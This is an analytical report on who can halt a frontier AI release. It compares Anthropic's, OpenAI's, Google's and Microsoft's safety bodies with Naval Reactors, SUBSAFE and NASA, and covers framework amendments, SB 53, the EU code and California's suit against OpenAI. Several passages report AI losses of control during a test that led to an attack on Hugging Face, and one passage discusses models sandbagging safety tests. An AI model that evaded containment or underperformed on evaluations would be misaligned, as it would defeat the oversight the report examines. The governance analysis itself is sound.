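Cases in which somebody should have stopped the work are more informative than a count of vetoes. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the test continue. Early repair can't explain why nobody stopped it, because the problem was real and hadn't been fixed. This is good evidence that OpenAI's checks on testing failed that summer, but not that management ignored the SAG or the SSC, since neither is known to have received the warnings.

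Some of the records that could show whether these bodies have stopped or delayed a model probably exist, in OpenAI's files on the SAG and in the internal criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If those records also show when each company set and changed its launch dates, an auditor could see whether a model changed after an objection, whether the reviewer had the evidence in time, and how often the chief executive rejected the advice. The companies could publish yearly totals of these cases without describing any vulnerabilities.

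## Who can change these rules, and what happens if a company ignores them?

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI help change the rules their safety reviewers rely on. Anthropic's board must approve a change, while OpenAI's chief executive can approve one alone, though the board may reverse it. Google does not name who approves changes to its framework. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act. None of these laws gives a company's safety officer or committee the power to stop a model.

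### Who can amend each framework

| Rules | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | The board | The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not specified | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the change and makes a recommendation |
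| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, executive leadership or one of several named officials | Not specified; the legal department runs the process | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material changes "for oversight" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not specified | Not specified | Unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |
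| The duties of the Director of Naval Reactors | Any member of Congress | Congress and the President, or Congress alone by overriding a veto | Congress can hear evidence from the Director |

At Anthropic, the RSO might be able to keep a weaker rule from reaching the board, because changes "will be proposed by the CEO and RSO." But as with the rule on approving Risk Reports, Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it does not have to give notice beforehand.

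Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks, such as letting the LTBT request external reviews. Others changed when the strictest rules apply. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up progress but the overall pace was constant or slowing. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim. But an RSO worried about a company's growing dependence on AI researchers now has less in the policy to cite, even though the section on the RSO's duties did not change.

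The SAG reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, as with its other recommendations. A chief executive has little need to rewrite the SAG's role, because he can already reject its advice. It would matter more if he changed the standards the SAG applies, such as the rule that a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. The SAG could object, but if the change were adopted, it would have to judge models by the new standard.

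The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has a more formal process for changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. The SSC sees those changes, but the framework does not give it a vote on them.

Google's rules for amending its framework are too vague to tell whether the Responsibility and Safety Council has any say. Google stopped naming the council in the framework in September 2025 and has not said who approved that change. The Deployment Safety Board's rules are not public. Microsoft and OpenAI would presumably both have to agree to change them, but either company could end the arrangement in practice by ignoring it.

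A Navy Secretary who wanted to change the duties of the Director of Naval Reactors would have to persuade Congress to change the law. This protects the Director from the people most likely to resent a refusal, but it also makes a bad rule slow to correct.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a commitment that many readers had taken as an unconditional promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready.

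The old promise always allowed exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version added cases in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and some people lost trust in the company when it dropped the commitment.

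Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. It said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build all the protections that later thresholds might require. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state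 hackers was "currently not possible."

GovAI reports another justification. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to avoid making the finding. An RSO who wanted to make it would have faced pressure from colleagues who understood the consequences.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and has not yet made a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument. In the second situation, Anthropic must at least match those competitors' overall protection before it goes ahead with the model. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic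 could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay the model.

Neither commitment covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. An RSO who wants to use the policy to insist on a delay therefore has to show what other companies are about to build and how well they will protect it. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether either commitment applies.

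GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, objected that removing the old commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic could admit the danger in a Risk Report and justify going ahead without causing the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reporting.

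The reviewers viewed the policy more favorably after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought Anthropic could have committed to more, for example by requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

The old commitment could have helped the RSO even if Anthropic would never have paused. Anthropic says the earlier policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological weapons, because staff had to treat the filters as a requirement for launching new models. An RSO could use that requirement to get engineers assigned to the work long before anyone discussed a pause. The new policy has a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic calls them nonbinding, and missing one does not delay a launch.

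### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements after a rival's careless release. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model has High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. It may adjust its safeguards only for the same kind of danger, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protections against biological weapons.

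The condition on overall risk is easiest to meet when the risk is already high. If criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, a second model with weak protections may add little danger. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival doesn't set a fixed minimum either. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own, as long as they remained somewhat stronger.

In the Friday example, suppose a rival had already released a similar hacking model with poor filters. The SAG could show that OpenAI's filters often failed, which would be a strong reason to wait under the ordinary standard. Under the clause, the chief executive could answer that OpenAI's filters were still better than the rival's and that waiting would hardly reduce the number of attacks. The framework does not require the board to approve the adjustment, so the chief executive would decide, as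 usual. At Anthropic, both the board and the LTBT would have to approve a decision that relied heavily on this kind of argument.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, which is some evidence that it has not adjusted its requirements, since it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment. But the SAG must consider other developers' models and safeguards whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could influence the SAG's advice without OpenAI formally invoking the clause.

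### What the outside rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on large developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law.

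The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
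| Publishing a framework | Large developers must publish one and review it every year | Large developers must publish one | Signatories give the full framework to the European Commission and publish a summary where necessary |
| Following it | A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law | Much the same as California | Signatories undertake to carry out their framework |
| Explaining changes | The developer publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same as California | Signatories record what changed and why |
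| Naming who is responsible | The developer describes its internal governance but need not name a safety officer | Much the same as California | Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
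| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large in California. A bigger company might find it cheaper to pay than to postpone an important model by a week, although it would also have to weigh the publicity and the possibility of several violations. The European maximum is a much stronger deterrent. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, it would be €600 million.

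### Whether any of them lets a safety role block a model

California and New York let companies decide who approves a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under California's SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. If a company's framework under SB 53 required a safety officer to approve every release, a release without that approval would break the law. The officer's right would still come from the company, which could remove it by amending the framework and publishing its reasons.

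This approach can discourage companies from making precise promises. A company that gives a named officer a veto could be fined for breaking that rule, while one that refers only to an "appropriate governance function," as Google does, takes on less legal risk because it can argue that almost any executive's approval was enough. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in these frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. If the state required each framework to name the person who accepts the remaining risk, it would at least be easier to prove that an objection had been ignored.

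The legal effect also depends on which document contains the right. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A chief executive who released a model over the RSO's refusal would arguably break the voluntary policy, but would break the SB 53 framework only if it also required the RSO's approval. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" instead of setting out the SAG's procedure itself. A court might have to decide whether that reference makes the procedure part of the legal commitment.

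The European code gives more detail on how a company should organise its safety work. Signatories should assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or an independent body, and make senior executives responsible for managing the risks their work creates. A different executive, who does not run the research or product development that creates the risk, should support and monitor risk management. An RSO who led Anthropic's research would be poorly suited to this last role, but the company could give it to someone else. Signatories should also give these roles the people, money, information and computing power they need.

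Even so, the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, but each company chooses who makes that judgment.

Some outsiders can block a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine it for refusing. An internal reviewer who lost an argument could hope the Commission would agree, but the decision would be the Commission's.

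SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents from retaliation if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law, including to the state's attorney general. If a chief executive overruled an RSO covered by this protection, the RSO could report the decision, and the company could not lawfully dismiss them for it. However, the company might release the model before the state had finished reviewing the complaint.

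### Enforcement by late 2026

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High risk for cybersecurity, apparently without specific safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its Preparedness Framework and that the model did not need those safeguards, but it accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous."

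The framework supports parts of both readings. Its safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity include protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. But the description of the danger beside that list mentions models that can also act for long periods without human direction. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI explained that it read the extra safeguards as applying only to models with that ability. A company that interprets its own ambiguous rule while releasing a model has a stake in the answer, so a safety reviewer who disagrees needs somebody else to rule on it. California does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint.

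Another limit is SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. California found that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an internal reviewer could have cited a legal standard as well as the company's own promise.

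State officials turned to older laws instead. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a coalition of attorneys general complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

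California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be used in the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

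California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair-competition law. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

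By the end of November 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appeared to have fined a developer for breaking its own framework. Bonta's suit could more directly affect who can stop a model, because he has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. A judgment or settlement could, for example, require the company to give a named person authority to halt dangerous tests. No such request appears in press accounts of the suit, but if a court ordered it, OpenAI's chief executive could not remove that authority by rewriting company policy.

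## How do the AI roles compare with Naval Reactors, and is the comparison fair?

None of the five AI bodies has as strong a position as the Director of Naval Reactors. The comparison is fair as a measure of power, but Naval Reactors is less useful as a model to copy, because the Director approves work that his own organisation has done. In the table, "not published" means no public document settles the point.

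| Role | Type of right | What it covers | Default if there is no agreement | Who can overrule | Appointment and removal | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Approval, shared with the chief executive | Risk Reports and "relevant" development and deployment decisions | Not published | Not published | Not published | Voluntary company policy |
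| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Advisory | Models and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework | The chief executive may go ahead | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee appoints members for one year; removal rules not published | Company policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Approval or a power to halt; the public wording supports both | Releases; probably also training and internal use | Not published | Probably the OpenAI Foundation's full board | The Foundation's board appoints; removal rules not published | Unpublished board resolution and contract, backed by an agreement with California |
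| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Advisory | Research, projects and collaborations | Not published | Not published | Not published | Company practice |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | Not published | Models above agreed capability thresholds, before release or use in a product | Not published | Not published | Not published | Arrangement between the companies; terms not published |
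| Director of Naval Reactors | Line and technical authority; an inferred right to approve reactors entering service | Naval reactors from design to disposal | A new reactor stays out of service; a ship already in service keeps sailing | The President, and probably the two Secretaries | The Navy and Energy Secretaries appoint for eight years with the President's approval; both must agree to end the term early | Executive order that stays in force until changed by law |

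The column on defaults has the most gaps. The SAG is the only AI body whose default is public, and that default favours going ahead.

### The night before a release

Suppose the model due for release on Friday has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company's framework allows the filter to miss at most 1 in 100 such requests. On Thursday evening, evaluators report that it misses 4 in 100. The chief executive wants to release the model on schedule and fix the filter next week.

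Anthropic does not publish a failure rate like this one, but it has committed to keeping its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it introduced to screen conversations for dangerous requests about weapons. If the new filter is less robust, the RSO can object that Friday's release would break this commitment. On the more natural reading of the policy, the release needs the consent of both the RSO and the chief executive, so the RSO can stop it by refusing. But the policy does not cover the case where the chief executive rejects that reading.

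OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and set a threshold it must meet. A miss rate of 4 in 100 would therefore be a clear failure of that safeguard. The whole set of safeguards would not automatically fail, because the company might stop the missed requests through monitoring or by banning accounts. The SAG could find the protections insufficient and propose releasing the model only to vetted biologists. The chief executive could reply that the other safeguards make up the difference, and would not need the SAG's consent.

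OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states more firmly that if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed" until further protections bring the risk down. An employee could quote that sentence, but it does not help much if the chief executive decides what is acceptable.

The SSC could stop the release if somebody told it about the test. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that company leadership will brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's main source of information would therefore be the chief executive's managers, and the post does not require a second briefing when a result changes at the last minute. The post also gives the power to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board," which leaves it unclear whether the committee can act alone. The 2025 agreement with California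 is clearer, because it names the committee itself.

The RSC could advise Google against the release, but Google is not known to need its consent. Google would need consent from the Launch Review forum and, if the model had reached one of Google's risk thresholds, from the unnamed governance function. If the function had accepted a safety case that assumed the filter missed 1 request in 100, staff would probably have to revise the case in light of the new result and submit it again.

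If the DSB still exists and Microsoft wants to use the model, the outcome is unclear because the board's rules are unpublished. It is not even clear whether a failed safeguard would reopen a review the board had finished.

### A valve that fails inspection

In the comparable naval case, a new submarine is due to begin sea trials in the morning. An inspector finds that a valve in the reactor's cooling system leaks more than the specification allows. The shipyard has a crew ready and a delivery date to meet, and the submarine programme's manager wants to sail and replace the valve afterwards.

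Here the submarine in effect stays at the pier until the Director certifies the plant. The Director can have the valve replaced, order tests to see whether the leak matters, or accept the valve as it is. The executive order also has a gap, since it sets out no appeal for the programme manager, but the reactor is shut down during a dispute.

The valve example also shows a weakness in the naval arrangement. If the Director wants to sail, the order does not require anyone else to agree that the leak is harmless. At Anthropic, if both signatures are necessary, a cautious chief executive could stop a release that the RSO was wrongly prepared to approve. The naval arrangement depends more on one person's judgment, but it gives that person a strong reason to be careful, because Directors go to sea on the trials of new submarines. A chief executive who releases a model with a leaky filter takes no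 comparable personal risk.

### Head of engineering or independent reviewer?

Naval Reactors develops what it approves, so its Director resembles a head of engineering more than the chair of a review committee, which makes the role stronger. On the night before the trials, the Director can call the engineers who designed the valve and know how much leakage the plant can tolerate, and order them to fix it. The SAG can only tell the chief executive that a filter is inadequate, because it can't assign staff to fix it.

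It also makes the role less independent. A Director who rejects the valve may be admitting that Naval Reactors wrote a poor specification or missed a problem at the factory. No outside body has a routine veto to make up for this.

The people in charge of the space shuttle had as much control over it as the Director has over a reactor, and they used that control to accept one exception after another. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers to them while also responsible for cost and schedule. The programme had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

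So ownership alone does not explain Naval Reactors' record. One difference is that the Director owns the reactor but not the ship, and other officials are responsible for delivering the ship on time. Another is that, according to the board, Naval Reactors insisted on hearing minority opinions before it made a decision. The board also noted that Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people since 1996 in the lessons of NASA's 1986 Challenger accident.

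To copy the Director faithfully, an AI company would have to give the final say on safety to the person who runs model development, along with the staff and computing power to fix problems. It would also have to make someone else responsible for launch dates and revenue, and protect the person with the final say from dismissal for eight years. Anthropic has come closest to the first part by making its chief science officer the RSO. It has not published anything resembling the other parts, and without them the arrangement looks more like the shuttle programme than Naval Reactors.

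### Can anyone measure whether a model is safe?

A reactor engineer can check a leak or the strength of a weld against a number in a specification, but AI developers often have no such number. Anthropic says it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. OpenAI treats the results of its capability tests as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

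Another difference from a reactor is that an AI model may be able to detect when it is being tested. OpenAI's framework includes a research category for "sandbagging," in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. Anthropic adds that AI systems, again unlike reactors, may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so the evidence itself could be suspect.

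These are serious objections to copying the Navy's detailed specifications, but weaker objections to giving somebody a veto, because safeguards are often easier to measure than capabilities. OpenAI lists possible measures such as how quickly staff fix a known way around the filters and how many accounts a tester can open before the company notices. A company could give a reviewer the right to refuse a release when one of these measures is outside its limit, and leave the harder questions to discussion.

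Who applies a standard also matters more when the standard is vague. Everyone can see when a filter has failed a numerical limit, but when the standard is a "strong argument" that the risk is low, the result depends on who has to be convinced. Critics can fairly object that a veto based on judgment is open to abuse and that a nervous reviewer could block useful models for poor reasons. An appeal to the board, with written reasons from both sides, would address much of this concern.

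### Competition, customers and speed

An AI company may lose its customers if it releases a model six months late, a risk the Navy does not face when a submarine is late. Anthropic also fears that delay would let careless rivals set the pace. On this view, the Director can be strict because nobody else sells reactors to the US Navy.

Naval Reactors had a Cold War rival in the Soviet Union, which was building nuclear submarines at the same time and had serious accidents with them. In July 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and radiation killed eight of the crew within weeks. The United States did not decide to accept the same risks to keep up. The parallel is imperfect, because a Soviet reactor accident mainly endangered the Soviet crew, whereas a dangerous model from one company can harm people everywhere, including the customers of a company that held back. Caution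 by a single AI developer may therefore achieve less than caution by a single navy.

Even so, the competition argument is mainly about how strict the standard should be, not who should apply it. Anthropic could keep a standard that takes rivals into account and still let the RSO decide whether a model meets it. A good reason to do so is that the chief executive has to raise money and win customers, so he feels the pressure of competition more than almost anyone else in the company.

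Naval Reactors has a single government customer, but this difference matters less than it seems. The Navy pays for its reactors whether or not they make a profit. But NASA also worked for the government, and the Columbia board found that schedule pressure had affected NASA's decisions. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Director of Naval Reactors has some protection from such pressure because somebody else is responsible for meeting the schedule.

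The pace of AI releases is a bigger difficulty. A class of submarines may stay in service for decades, and Naval Reactors has years to examine a design before construction. AI companies replace their leading models within months. OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests and run slower, deeper studies only occasionally. A reviewer who needed a year to certify each model would finish after the company had already replaced it.

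A company can reduce this problem by reviewing safeguards separately from models. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few protections beyond those it has already tested, so a reviewer could approve a filter once, set its permitted failure rate, and look closely only at what has changed. Starting work on safeguards earlier also helps. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was building alignment and security safeguards into its models earlier in their development. This is closer to how the Director works, since most of the Director's influence comes long before sea trials. Engineers may also be able to repair a software filter in a few days, while a new reactor part can take months to make.

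### NASA's attempt to borrow the idea

NASA tried to copy the Navy, so it is the best test of whether another organisation can. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew members. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

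The accident board looked for organisations that had run dangerous technology for a long time with few disasters. It chose Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, among others, while accepting that they differed from NASA in size and mission. Its main organisational recommendation was an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. Only this authority would set technical standards and grant waivers to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

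That last condition departs from the Naval Reactors model, because the board wanted the Director's control over requirements without the Director's role as the builder.

NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. By 2005 the chief engineer was delegating that authority to senior engineers called warrant holders, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or for a technical discipline. The Navy used similar warrants. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia, whose specialists could investigate a problem without asking the programme involved for money.

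The arrangement soon changed. In the two years after Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, the agency moved technical authority into the ordinary management of its field centres. It now runs from the administrator through the chief engineer and the centre directors to engineers who work alongside each programme. Safety and medical officials have parallel lines of authority. The programmes still do not pay for these engineers, and a programme manager still needs their formal concurrence to accept certain safety risks. Disputes go up both chains and can reach the administrator.

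NASA had sensible reasons for the change. A few warrant holders could not follow every technical decision in a large agency, and engineers who work with a programme every day notice more. But centre directors want their centres to win work from the programmes, which gives them a reason to keep programme managers happy. The revised system is further from what the board recommended. NASA could revise it so quickly because the authority rested on agency policy, whereas the Director's rests on law.

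A disagreement soon arose under the new arrangement. In June 2006, at the final review before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to recommend a launch because they were worried about foam coming off some of the fuel tank's ramps. Griffin overruled them. He argued that even if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station, so the danger was more to the vehicle and the programme than to the people. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely.

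The technical authority's objection had some effect, even though Griffin, the head of the agency, launched over it. The objectors were named, they put their refusal on the record, and Griffin had to explain publicly why he disagreed. None of the AI companies' pauses and releases has produced a comparable public record of who objected and who decided. The safe landing does not settle whether Griffin was right, because a risky flight will usually succeed.

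The same caution applies to the shuttle's later record. After the accident, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. But it had lost two vehicles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. The record is therefore compatible with either a large improvement in safety or no improvement.

### SUBSAFE's division of powers

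SUBSAFE may be a better comparison for AI companies than Naval Reactors. The Navy created it after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the systems that let it recover from flooding. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

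The programme divides power among three groups:

- Programme managers are responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and performance. They can choose among technically acceptable options but cannot decide for themselves what is acceptable.
- The technical authority consists of engineers who set the requirements and decide whether to allow an exception. They do not answer for the delivery date.
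- Safety and quality assurance staff check that the work complies with the requirements. They ask for evidence such as measurements and test records, and do not accept an engineer's assurance that a part is probably fine.

If a pipe joint fails its test the day before a submarine sails, the programme manager can repair it, replace it or wait, but cannot declare it good enough. The technical authority can allow an exception but has to justify it in writing. The assurance staff can refuse to certify the submarine if the records are missing.

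Under the same division of authority, the executive responsible for the product could decide on Thursday night to delay the release, repair the biological weapons filter or offer the model only to vetted customers, as long as the chosen option met the standard. A separate technical authority would decide whether missing 4 requests in 100 was tolerable. A third group would check that the evaluators had tested the version the company planned to release and that nobody had dropped the difficult questions from the test. The chief executive would still control the business but could no longer settle the technical question alone.

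The AI companies already have pieces of this system. OpenAI's SAG does much of a technical authority's work by approving threat models and assessing safeguards, but it cannot refuse an exception. Anthropic's RSO interprets the rules, oversees compliance and shares the final decision, so one person has duties that SUBSAFE would divide. An outside firm's yearly check of Anthropic's compliance is a form of assurance, but it comes long after most releases.

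Adopting the SUBSAFE model would change a company less than adopting the Naval Reactors model, because research and products would stay under their existing managers. But if the chief executive could replace the head of the technical authority during a dispute, the authority would have little real independence, so the board would have to control that appointment. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow subject. Engineers can list the joints and valves that keep water out of a submarine, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe.

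A good division of powers also doesn't guarantee good evidence. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying the results of strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She had falsified results for about three decades. The Navy had separate people to build, approve and check its submarines, but they all relied on her numbers.
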